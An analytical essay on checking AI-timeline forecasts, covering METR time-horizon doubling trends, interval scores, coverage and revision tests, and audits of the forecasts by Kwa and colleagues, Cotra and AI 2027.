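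For a forecast, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. A constant factor of 33 is a level error of five doublings. If real-work horizons are also growing more slowly, there is a slope error on top. This table starts from Faisal's 40 hours in November 2026:

| Assumption | 167 hours | 250,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark horizon, doubling every 110 days | July 2027 | September 2030 |
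| Real-work horizon five doublings lower, same growth | January 2029 | March 2032 |
| Five doublings lower, doubling every 220 days | February 2031 | June 2037 |

The constant gap adds 18 months to both dates. Halving the growth rate adds another two years to the earlier date and more than five to the later date.

Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* (2026) report, from November, is the source of his data. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives some of its figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

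| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures give a rough estimate of the growth rate. If we treat each band as a single task length at its geometric midpoint and draw the kind of curve METR uses through each month's two points, the 50% horizon is about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. At that rate it doubles every five months, which is close to the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from 13 to 16 minutes, a rate that would double it every 19 months.

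The two rates differ because October's curve is shallower. If both months' curves were equally steep, the 50% and 80% horizons would both have doubled about every three and a half months. The 80% horizon's apparently slower growth therefore depends on the steepness of a curve drawn through two points and extended to tasks far shorter than either band. OpenAI presumably had more data for its estimate, but an 80% horizon measured in minutes is sensitive to the same problem.

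Impossible requests could also lower an agent's success rate, an objection that Naam's post lists among its critics' replies. If 10% of the tasks that researchers delegate can't be done as described, an agent needs to complete about 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If 20% are impossible, no agent can exceed 80% at any task length.

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the success rates don't isolate changes in capability. If they handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, the success rates understate progress. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code to run and serve models, so a change in the mix alone could change the average considerably. The September report found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, which would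 count against an agent here but might take a researcher only a minute.

Other benchmarks tend to differ from METR's more in the length of the time horizon than in how fast it doubles. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different set of machine-learning problems, gives a doubling time of 4.8 months (3.8 to 5.8), close to METR's. But its horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is 38 hours, about three times METR's. METR also found similar exponential trends in other domains, with horizons of very different lengths.

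A large gap in level between benchmarks and real work is well supported. Slower growth on real work is possible but unproven, so a forecaster could use the constant gap for the main estimate and report the slower-growth case separately. Adding the gap would count it twice if the forecaster has already raised the threshold because real research is messier than a benchmark.

### Combining the assumptions

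A forecaster can combine shapes, periods and thresholds in a weighted mixture. In each run of the simulation, the forecaster picks a shape according to its weight, then a threshold, then a set of trend parameters from the fit for that shape. The starting growth rate and the acceleration should come from the same draw, because a curve that accelerates more can fit the same record with slower early growth.

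The variance of a mixture has two parts:

Var = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

Here wᵢ is the weight on assumption i, μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the forecast dates under that assumption, and μ is the overall mean. The first part is the average variance within each assumption, and the second is the variance of the means between assumptions.

If we give the linear path a weight of 50% and the quadratic and the power law 25% each, the Bayesian post's dates for 125 years have an overall mean of May 2031 and a standard deviation of about 17 months, compared with seven for the linear path alone. Two-thirds of the variance comes from differences between the three shapes. May 2031 is just outside the linear path's own 95% interval, so someone who believes in steady growth would consider that date very unlikely.

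The weights can't come from the data when all the shapes fit about equally well, so a forecaster who publishes a mixture should also publish the dates for each shape. Readers with different views can then reweight them.

A mixture makes sense when the forecaster has one event in mind and is unsure about the facts, such as how fast horizons will grow or which horizon Automated Coder corresponds to. It makes less sense for a choice between definitions, because crossing 167 hours and crossing 250,000 hours are different events, and averaging their dates doesn't forecast when either will happen.

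A forecast also needs to assign a probability to paths that never reach the threshold. If a forecaster gives 20% to the saturating path, a fifth of the simulated futures never reach the threshold, so the forecast has no mean date and no 90th percentile. It still has a median, which is the date by which 62.5% of the other futures have reached the threshold.

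## Judging whether a stated date range is honest

An 80% date range is honest if the forecaster still gives the event an 80% chance of falling inside it after allowing for every source of error they know about. Readers can check this only indirectly, by comparing the range with the forecaster's own inputs and later with what happens.

### Four kinds of range

Some date ranges are too narrow for the inputs behind them, which a reader can check with simple arithmetic. In the worked example with a 250,000-hour threshold, uncertainty in the doubling time alone spread the date over 2.3 years. A forecaster who had those inputs and published a 95% range of one year would have left out uncertainty that they had reported themselves.

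Other ranges are correct only under certain assumptions, but the forecaster presents them as unconditional. Assuming steady exponential growth, the Bayesian re-analysis in the previous section estimated that AI would reach a 125-year horizon between June 2031 and October 2033. Quoting those dates without mentioning steady growth makes a much stronger claim. If a forecaster gives the assumptions a 70% chance of holding, an 80% conditional range guarantees only a 56% chance (0.7 × 0.8) of containing the event. Any further probability has to come from futures in which the assumptions fail.

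A forecast can leave its assumptions unclear by accident. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not made clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of its forecasters had assumed they did not. The group now states that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

A forecaster may also widen a range by judgement and say so. In the same update, Brendan Halstead thought the group's model was too confident in giving Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead cut these to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubles the chance that it arrives after January 2035. The adjustment is subjective, but readers can see both sets of numbers and use whichever they trust more.

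A forecaster who widens a date range without explanation may well make it more accurate, since ranges based only on how well a model fits past data tend to be too narrow. But readers can't tell whether the extra years allow for a change in the trend or new regulation, or simply reflect the forecaster's wish not to be wrong. A reader who then adds their own allowance for regulation may count it twice.

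### Questions for a published forecast

Six questions are usually enough to work out which kind of range a forecaster has published.

| Question | A good answer |
|---|---|
| Which errors did the forecaster sample? | A list with a size for each error, and a note of known errors left out |
| Did they draw related errors jointly? | Each simulated trend takes its slope and level from the same fit |
| Which trend shapes and thresholds did they include? | A weight for each, with separate dates for each shape |
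| What is the range conditional on? | A statement beside the range, ideally with the probability that the condition holds |
| Which percentiles does it report? | At least the 10th, 50th and 90th, plus the chance that the event never happens |
| Can readers rerun it? | Public code and data, with inputs that readers can change |

A forecast can sample many sources of error and still omit the largest one. In the earlier 167-hour example, a forecaster who modelled everything else carefully but held the threshold fixed would have left out three-quarters of the variance.

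If a forecaster drew the slope and level independently, a reader has to rerun the simulation to learn whether the range is too narrow or too wide.

Epidemic forecasting sets a higher standard for reporting percentiles than most AI forecasts meet. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) reports that the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of US cases and deaths, asked each team for 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 99th. In a date forecast, that many percentiles can show a long tail of late dates that a single range would hide.

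Public code helps only if someone uses it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that outside researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models based on computing power or check them for coding errors. The AI Futures Project makes this easier than most forecasters do, with a public page for sensitivity analysis and a model whose inputs visitors can change. A useful first check is to reproduce the published range, then remove one source of uncertainty at a time. If removing a supposedly major one barely changes the range, the forecaster probably didn't sample it properly.

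### Coverage and the interval score

**Coverage** is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. A forecaster's 80% ranges should contain about 80% of outcomes. A much lower share suggests overconfidence, and a much higher one suggests the ranges are too wide.

Small samples are weak evidence of coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. Over ten forecasts, someone whose 80% ranges catch 80% of outcomes in the long run still has a 12% chance of six or fewer hits, and someone whose 80% ranges catch only half has a 17% chance of seven or more. Telling 60% coverage from 80% with any reliability takes about 30 independent outcomes.

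Forecasters can partly check whether a range is honest before any outcomes arrive, by simulating data with a known doubling time and counting how often their method's interval contains the true value. Statisticians judge other kinds of interval this way, and *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) does so for intervals around an estimated proportion. The check only shows whether the method works when its assumptions are true.

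Coverage is also easy to game. A forecaster could publish four ranges that run from tomorrow to the year 3000 and a fifth that lasts one afternoon, and achieve 80% coverage without knowing anything. The **interval score** prevents this by adding a penalty for misses to the width of the range:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the range)

Here l and u are the ends of the range, and α is the probability outside it, which is 0.2 for an 80% range. The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the range. Lower scores are better.

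Suppose an 80% range runs from January 2028 to January 2031, and the milestone arrives in July 2027. The range is three years wide and missed by half a year, so its score is 3 + 10 × 0.5 = 8. A range from January 2027 to January 2033 would do better, with a score of 6 (lower is better). If the milestone had arrived in 2029, the narrower range would have done better, scoring 3 against 6.

The multiplier 2/α rewards forecasters for stating the range they actually believe. Moving the late end of an 80% range one month later always adds one month to the score, but it removes ten months of penalty if the event comes after the new end. The move therefore lowers the expected score as long as the chance of a later arrival is above 10%. Forecasters do best by putting the late end at what they believe is the 90th percentile and, by the same reasoning, the early end at the 10th. For a 95% range the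 multiplier is 40, so it makes sense to compare scores only between ranges at the same level.

Bracher and colleagues recommend averaging scores over many forecasts, and also examining short and long forecasts separately, because the long ones vary more and can dominate the average. They also show that the choice of score matters when all the forecasts miss badly. In their example, two forecasts of a count have means of 60 and 80, and the outcome is 190. The lower forecast does better on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, because it is more spread out. The higher one does better on a weighted average of interval scores at several levels because it was closer.

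Date forecasts are harder to score fairly because milestones that arrive early can be scored first. If someone in 2028 scores only the milestones that have already happened, the sample will favor early arrivals, and most forecasts will look too late. It is fairer to include every milestone and ask whether it had happened by a fixed date. A milestone that is late can also be scored provisionally before it happens. If the event in the example hasn't happened by January 2032, the range ending in January 2031 already has a score of at least 13.

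### The revision test

Forecasters revise their dates long before the event, and the size of those revisions is evidence too. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, proved that for a coherent forecaster, the expected squared changes in the mean add up to the variance removed:

E[Σ (μₜ₊₁ − μₜ)²] = V₀ − E[V_T]

Here μₜ is the mean date at revision t, V₀ is the variance of the first forecast, and V_T is the variance of the last. If the forecasts continue until the event happens, V_T is zero, and the squared changes in μₜ should add up, on average, to V₀.

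This follows from the mixture formula in the previous section. Today's distribution is a mixture of the distributions the forecaster might hold in three months, so its variance is the average variance of those distributions plus the variance of their means. Those means must average to today's mean, because a forecaster who expects the mean to shift in one direction should shift it now. The variance of the means is therefore the expected squared change in the mean.

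Suppose two forecasters each have a mean date six years away and move it by a year within three months. Their published 80% ranges were two years wide for one and eight years wide for the other. The table's figures are based on roughly normal distributions and on evidence arriving evenly over the 24 quarters.

| | Two-year range | Eight-year range |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.78 years | 3.1 years |
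| Variance (years squared) | 0.61 | 9.7 |
| Typical change in three months | about 2 months | about 8 months |
| A one-year change, squared, as a share of the variance | 164% | 10% |

The revision is a bit larger than usual for the forecaster with the eight-year range. The forecaster with the two-year range has moved their date more in one quarter than they should have expected to move it over the whole six years.

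That still doesn't prove incoherence, because the equality holds only on average. The second forecaster might have been waiting for one decisive report, with a 30% chance of moving the date a year earlier and a 30% chance of moving it a year later. The variance would then be 0.6, and the chance of a one-year revision would be 60%. Without assumptions about how evidence arrives, a reader can reject coherence at the usual 5% level only if the squared changes add up to at least 20 times the starting variance. For a two-year range, a single revision would have to be about three and a half years to reach that threshold.

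The width of a range after a revision helps in judging whether the range is honest. A decisive report should leave much less uncertainty, so a large shift in the forecast is more suspicious if the range stays just as wide. But a range can stay wide for innocent reasons. One of the AI Futures Project's authors told a reader that their uncertainty should fall on average but could easily rise if progress looked slow, because later dates are more spread out.

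The test is more powerful with many forecasts. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes the standard procedure, which is to subtract the reduction in uncertainty from the amount of movement in each series of beliefs, then test whether the average difference is zero. When Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified.

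Repeated shifts of a forecast date in one direction are weaker evidence against the forecaster than they appear. If an event has the same chance of happening every year and the mean wait is ten years, each year without the event makes the mean date one year later. The forecaster is still coherent, because each year also had a nearly 10% chance of bringing the event, which would have moved the date more than nine years earlier.

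### Medians and missing ranges

Most AI forecasters publish medians, but the equality applies only to means. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to a fast scenario that arrives in 2028 and a 40% chance to a slow one that arrives in 2040. If new evidence raises the slow scenario to 55%, the median moves 12 years later, while the mean moves less than two. When the distribution is skewed, the median can also drift in a predictable direction even if the forecaster is coherent.

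A forecaster who publishes dates without ranges can't fail the test. Augenblick and Rabin proved that any sequence of means, however erratic, could be very likely for some coherent forecaster with a large enough variance. Dated records such as the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* are therefore most useful when they give the distribution behind each median.

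Probabilities for a fixed date avoid both problems. If p is the chance that Automated Coder arrives by January 2030, the variance is p(1 − p), so the forecaster doesn't have to supply a range. A forecaster who starts at 20% should expect the squared changes in that probability to total 0.16 by the time the answer is known. Moving from 20% to 50%, back to 20% and up to 50% again already brings the total to 0.27. Fixed-date probabilities also work for forecasters who think the event may never happen and so have no mean date.

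### Too few independent results

None of these tests is much use yet for judging forecasts of the dates that matter most. Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecast of artificial general intelligence has come due, and that people who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may not be on long, vague ones. Forecasts of when the first Automated Coder will arrive can also be checked against only one event.

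Adding more forecasters helps less than it seems to, because they tend to be wrong together. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, AI researchers and the public all expected slower progress than occurred, and only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic. If the hits and misses of 20 forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they give about as much information about average coverage as those of two independent forecasters.

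Forecasters' revisions are linked in the same way. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters moved their medians about a year and a half earlier over three months. Both cited METR's new suite and the same newly tested models, so their changes are closer to one revision than to two independent ones.

Forecasters can learn from intermediate results, which arrive sooner. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared progress on several measures with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. But measures of AI progress tend to rise together, so a dozen of them may provide only a few independent tests.

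The outcome used to check a forecast may also be uncertain. Lifland and colleagues estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, a result that had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model. But nobody had measured the speed-up directly. The figure came from METR's estimate of total acceleration at Anthropic, and at the low end of METR's range the model might have done reasonably well.

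Even after a horizon has been measured, it can be unclear whether it fell within the forecast range. Cotra's 60% range for the best horizon at the end of 2026 was 15 to 40 hours, and the figure reported in November was about 40. A small change in the task suite could move the figure outside the range, although it would barely affect the interval score. Cotra could have avoided some of this ambiguity by naming the suite in advance.

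If governments or companies deliberately slow AI development, nobody will find out when Automated Coder would have arrived without the slowdown, so forecasts that assume no slowdown can't be checked against a date. Forecasters could then be scored only on what happened before the slowdown and on the probability they gave to it.

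## Checking forecasts that extend the measured trend

Some forecasters extend the horizon trend without modelling any speed-up from AI doing AI research. Two of these forecasts are old enough to compare with later measurements. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues forecast when AI would reach a one-month horizon, and in January 2026, Cotra forecast the best horizon at the end of that year. Horizons have since grown faster than either central estimate implied.

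### The one-month forecast

Kwa and colleagues forecast with 80% confidence that AI will reach a 167-hour horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2030, with a central estimate of mid-2029. To get this range, they altered their data in five ways, 10,000 times each, and recorded when each new trend line reached 167 hours.

| Row of the analysis | What changes each time | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Which tasks are in the suite | The kinds of task METR builds |
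| Runs | Which attempts count | The software that runs the agents |
| Models | Which models the trend line is fitted to | The exponential shape |
| Weighting and regularization | Which of ten settings the fit uses | The S-shaped success curve |
| Baseline noise | Every task's length, by its own random factor | Any bias that many tasks share |

For each row, their chart shows the middle half of the dates as a box and the 10th to 90th percentiles as whiskers. They also combined the sources of uncertainty, once for the whole record and once for 2024 and 2025 alone. In an earlier version of the paper, they attributed most of the combined uncertainty to tasks and runs.

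Some rows test the forecast less thoroughly than others. Ten settings can produce at most ten different dates, however many times the software draws from them. The baseline-noise row gives each task an independent error, so it can't show what happens if METR overestimated the length of most of the long tasks.

The forecast does well on several of the audit questions. The analysis refits the line for each perturbation, so the slope and level always come from the same fit. The chart gives four percentiles, and METR has published its code and data. However, the analysis tries only one trend shape and one threshold.

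The late end of the range also depends on which page of the paper someone reads:

| Version | 80% range | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Late 2028 to early 2031 | Late 2029 |
| Latest version, introduction | Mid-2028 to mid-2031 | Not given |
| Latest version, conclusion | Mid-2028 to mid-2030 | Mid-2029 |

Mid-2031 is probably a mistake for mid-2030. Both versions describe the range as about two years wide, which fits mid-2030 but not mid-2031. The early end and the central estimate each moved a few months earlier between versions, so the late end should have moved earlier too.

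### Whether the range follows from the doubling time

The doubling time behind the forecast was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The matching 80% interval is about 180 to 229 days. There are two simple ways to turn that into dates:

| Calculation | 80% range | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Start from o3's 110 minutes and vary the doubling time | July 2028 to May 2029 | 10 months |
| Tilt the trend line around the middle of the record | September 2028 to February 2030 | 17 months |
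| Published range | Mid-2028 to mid-2030 | 24 months |

The first calculation treats o3's horizon as exact and starts too high, because o3 was above the trend. A central date of mid-2029 implies that the trend line was at about 58 minutes when o3 came out, roughly half of o3's measured horizon.

The second calculation counts slope error from the middle of the record, around mid-2023. The published range is even wider because it also includes error in the line's level and uncertainty from the models, settings and baseline noise that METR's interval for the doubling time leaves out. The published range is therefore wide enough for its inputs.

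### What the range leaves out

Kwa and colleagues note in the chart's caption that the chart excludes future changes in the trend and doubts about external validity, meaning whether results on METR's tasks carry over to real work. They call these "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty". They therefore label the range of mid-2028 to mid-2030 as conditional, but they give neither a probability that the conditions hold nor a wider, unconditional range.

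A reader can roughly estimate the full 80% range from the word "majority". If the omitted sources account for half of the total variance, the full range is 1.4 times as wide as the published one, or early 2028 to late 2030. If they account for three-quarters, the range doubles to four years, from mid-2027 to mid-2031. Both calculations keep the same central date and assume the errors are roughly symmetrical.

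Some of the paper's other results make three-quarters plausible. In one experiment, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix five issues in METR's own software, and the AI agents' success rates matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If the milestone is a month of a maintainer's work, the threshold is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings higher, which adds 16 to 28 months at 207 days per doubling. Five issues are a very small sample, but the choice between maintainers' and contractors' times could move the date by as much as the whole published range.

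A change in the trend could shift the forecast just as much in the other direction. Extending the 2024–2025 trend alone puts half the probability in late 2026 and 2027, around two years before the main estimate. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in this trend, which is based on seven models. They thought training models to act as agents might keep growth fast or might have been a one-off boost. They expected limits on computing power to slow growth somewhat.

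In the earlier version, they also thought substantial automation of AI research was likely once horizons reached tens of hours, which happens before the trend reaches 167 hours. The range therefore leaves out a speed-up that they expected to begin before the forecast date.

### How others repeated the dates

An article on the site ascii.co.uk, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), lists among its key points that the trend suggests AI will handle month-long tasks "by 2027-2031". This range appears to combine the early date from the 2024–2025 trend with the late date from the paper's introduction. It is wider than the published range, so it is probably a better unconditional forecast, though apparently by accident. None of the key points mentions that the trend could change. One does cast doubt on real-world performance, reporting that human maintainers rejected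 half of the AI code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a software benchmark.

The course page *AI Doubling Rate* gives a single forecast date with no range. Starting from a horizon of five hours in November 2025, it forecasts 160 hours in October 2028 "if the 7-month doubling rate continues". Its table also forecasts 40 hours in August 2027, nine months after horizons apparently reached that length.

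The two pages show that the qualification can be lost in different ways, and that readers can't tell from the word "if" alone how uncertain the date is. Two pages are too few to show how often the qualification is kept.

### The one-month forecast against later measurements

Faisal's figure of about 40 hours for November 2026 is the newest available, though it is second-hand and has no interval. The next table compares it with three projections from the 2025 paper. The last projection uses the 143-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2024 models.

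| Projection for 20 November 2026 | Horizon |
|---|---|
| Long-run trend line, doubling every 207 days | 7 hours |
| From o3's measured horizon, doubling every 207 days | 13 hours |
| From o3's measured horizon, doubling every 143 days | 31 hours |
| Reported | about 40 hours |

The long-run line is 2.6 doublings too low. About 0.9 of that gap already existed in April 2025, when o3 was above the line, and the other 1.6 or so comes from faster growth since then. The increase from o3's 110 minutes to 40 hours is 4.4 doublings in 19 months, or about one every 130 days. The true pace was probably slightly faster, because METR published its figures some time after the models came out.

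A difference between the suites could explain part of the gap. But ErnestScribbler's possible level shift, a factor of 2.3, equals only 1.2 doublings, and explaining the whole gap would require a factor of nearly six.

Nobody has yet reported a 167-hour horizon, so the forecast can only be scored provisionally. At the pace Faisal reports, the trend reaches 167 hours in July 2027, two years before the central estimate and a year before the early end of the 80% range. If the range were an unconditional forecast with a normal distribution, a date that early would have had about a 0.5% chance. If the range were doubled to four years, July 2027 would be at its early end.

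Combining the two published trends with equal weight would also have helped. The 80% range would then run from roughly late 2026 to early 2030. For a crossing in July 2027, its interval score would be 3.3, compared with 12 for the published range (lower is better). Someone reading the paper in 2025 could have combined the trends without any new data, although equal weights would have meant trusting the short trend more than its authors did.

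### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra started from Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour time horizon and the long-run growth rate, then raised the median forecast to 24 hours because the trend might have sped up.

The forecast's median and percentiles, and a new guess that Cotra made in March, each imply a doubling time, counting from the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025:

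| Forecast | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| January, 20th percentile | 15 hours | 254 days |
| January, median | 24 hours | 178 days |
| January, 80th percentile | 40 hours | 134 days |
| March, new guess | over 100 hours | under 93 days |

Two weeks after the forecast, METR published TH1.1, with an estimated doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. At that rate, a five-hour time horizon would grow to 42 hours by the end of the year. METR's new central estimate was slightly faster than a pace that Cotra had given progress only a 20% chance of exceeding.

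The January range came from judgement, with no simulation behind it. Its width is about what the known errors would suggest. If the distribution is normal on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation is 0.84 doublings. Three sources of error roughly account for that:

- **Growth rate:** METR's interval of 129 to 211 days, the one available in January for models since 2023, contributes 0.3 doublings over 13 months.
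- **Scatter:** individual models fall about half a doubling from the trend line.
- **Starting horizon:** Opus 4.5's interval on TH1.1 adds 0.54 doublings.

Together these come to 0.8. But on TH1, the suite in use when Cotra made the forecast, the interval for Opus 4.5 was much wider, and its standard deviation alone was about 0.9. Some of that error would cancel if METR measured later models on the same tasks. That total also leaves out the largest uncertainty, which was the choice of which years to fit. Starting from five hours, METR's TH1.1 trends give 21 hours for the end of 2026 if fitted to data since 2019 and 115 hours if fitted to data since 2024.

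### Why Cotra revised it within two months

The January median implied a horizon of about 6.7 hours by the time Claude Opus 4.6 came out. The model's measured horizon was about 12 hours, but the interval (5.3 to 66 hours) included 6.7, so this measurement alone was weak evidence that the forecast was wrong.

Cotra didn't take it literally either, and gave other reasons for revising the forecast. METR's suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Outside the suite, AI agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, though not perfectly. Either project would take a person weeks or months. With ten months of progress still to come, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours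 by then.

The January distribution gave less than a 1% chance of a horizon above 100 hours, so this was a very large revision. Measured in doublings, the squared change was at least six times the January variance. That is well short of the twenty times needed to reject coherence without further assumptions, but it suggests that the upper end of the January range was too low to allow for what Cotra could have learned in two months.

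The new guess had no percentiles, and Cotra doubted that anyone could test it. METR might struggle to build enough new tasks of the same kind. Because long projects can often be split up, one of Cotra's colleagues proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A horizon defined that way would be a different quantity, so no one could score the January or March forecast against it directly.

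### Scoring against an uncertain outcome

Forty hours in late November is at the 80th percentile of the January forecast. If the trend continues at 110 days per doubling, it will reach about 52 hours on 31 December, roughly the 91st percentile. The January median would then be too low by 1.1 doublings, and the revised guess from March, 100 hours, would be too high by almost as much.

Naam's reconstruction from benchmark scores points to the opposite conclusion. It puts the best 80% horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours. If 50% horizons are still four to six times longer, as they were in 2025, the best 50% horizon would be 107 to 160 hours. That would make the March guess about right and the January range far too low. METR's direct measurement deserves more weight than a reconstruction, but TH1.1 could not measure horizons this long, and TH2's estimates might be higher or lower than TH1.1's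 would be.

Scoring such a forecast starts with deciding whether it predicted the published estimate or the true horizon. A forecast of the published estimate can be scored against a single number, and its range should have allowed for measurement error. The true horizon is known only as a distribution, so the fairest way to score a forecast of it is to average the score over that distribution.

Suppose the 40-hour estimate has a standard deviation of 0.54 doublings, the same as Opus 4.5's on TH1.1. The table compares Cotra's 60% range with a wider alternative, using the interval score in doublings:

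| 60% range | Score if the horizon is exactly 40 hours | Average score if the horizon is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 40 hours | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 12 to 50 hours | 2.1 | 2.5 |

The two ranges score almost the same when the scorer accounts for uncertainty in the 40-hour estimate, because there is about a 50% chance that the true horizon was above 40 hours. The narrower range looks clearly better only if the scorer treats 40 hours as exact. A scorer who ignores the outcome's interval can therefore reward a forecaster for a range that barely included a noisy estimate.

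Averaging doesn't properly handle errors that affect both the starting horizon and the outcome. If METR's human times are all too long by a factor of two, the true horizon was 2.5 hours in January's starting data and 20 hours in November. A forecaster who started from METR's five hours shouldn't lose points for METR's error. Scoring the number of doublings since the forecast removes the shared error. The reported figures give three doublings in almost exactly a year, while Cotra's median implied about two.

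For this to work, the old and new models need measurements on the same suite. When METR introduced TH1.1, it re-estimated horizons for 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and the oldest would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools. METR can also take a while to measure new models and may skip some releases. Forecasters should therefore specify whether a forecast for 31 December refers to the best model released by then or the best one measured by then. Fithian recommends reading horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially when a suite expands to longer tasks. A scorer could use those plots to check whether the new suite extends the old scale.

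### A wrong doubling time or a range that was too narrow

A forecaster can get the central doubling time wrong and still give a reasonable range, because the range is supposed to allow for that error. A reviewer can check the two separately by comparing the doubling time observed since the forecast first with the central estimate and then with the range.

| | One-month forecast | Cotra's January forecast |
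|---|---|---|
| Central doubling time | 207 days | 178 days |
| Pace up to November 2026 | about 130 days | about 120 days |
| Doubling times within the 95% range | 166 to 240 days | about 100 to 600 days |

Both central doubling times were too long for the period that followed. The newer pace is well outside the interval behind the one-month forecast, but inside Cotra's. If METR's November figure is right, Cotra's forecast was too slow, but one outcome near the 80th or 90th percentile is not enough to tell whether its interval was also too narrow.

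The one-month forecast went wrong for a different reason, which is that the growth rate changed after April 2025. Its interval described the earlier trend reasonably well, since METR's later estimates for 2019–2025 (196 and 197 days) fall well within it. More tasks or more attempts would have narrowed the interval around the old rate and made it a worse forecast.

Signs of faster growth at the time included the 143-day doubling time for 2024 models and o3's position above the trend. By January, Cotra could also use ryan_greenblatt's August 2025 doubling times, which were 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Starting from five hours, those rates lead to 19, 23 and 39 hours at the end of 2026. Cotra's median was close to 23 hours, which left the 39-hour result near the upper edge of the range and most outcomes with further acceleration outside it.

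## Checking the AI 2027 and AI Futures forecasts

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind the scenario *AI 2027*, used a median doubling time of 4.5 months, which is shorter than those in the previous section. The best 50% horizon has since doubled about every 130 days, or 4.3 months, but the forecast was for 80% horizons, which by the end of 2025 had grown more slowly than Lifland expected. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates by years, first later and then earlier, and new estimates of the doubling time explain only part of that change.

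### The April 2025 forecast

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic forecast when AI will reach superhuman coder (SC), a more demanding milestone than Automated Coder. A company reaches SC when it can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

Their simpler method extends METR's trend in 80% time horizons. Its inputs are below, with 80% ranges in brackets and a year of work counted as 2,000 hours.

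| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 15 minutes, no range | 15 minutes, no range |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Threshold | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Chance that doublings stay the same length | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that each takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |

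The simulation then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracts about one because companies have better models than they release, and speeds progress up as AI begins to help with research.

A second method starts with the date when AI matches the best human scores on METR's RE-Bench research problems. It then adds time for skills that RE-Bench doesn't test, such as working in large codebases or from vague instructions. Three professional forecasters from the group FutureSearch also gave dates for this method. Each cell shows a median and an 80% range:

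| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| RE-Bench and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| After adjusting by judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Lifland and Jurkovic's doubling-time range is about five times as wide, on a logarithmic scale, as METR's interval for the 207-day trend converted to an 80% interval. They wanted to cover both the seven-month trend since 2019 and the 3.5-month trend since 2024, so their range allows for error in the doubling time, including doubt about which years to fit.

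We can vary Lifland's inputs one at a time to see which matter most. With every input at its median and steady growth, reaching the threshold takes 16.3 doublings, or 73 months. The next table leaves out the speed-up from AI research and the two small adjustments.

| Input varied | Wait |
|---|---|
| Starting horizon, if as uncertain as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon | 71 to 76 months |
| Threshold, 1 month to 1,200 years | 42 to 104 months |
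| Doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months | 41 to 147 months |
| Trend shape, from 10% faster to 10% slower per doubling | 37 to 168 months |

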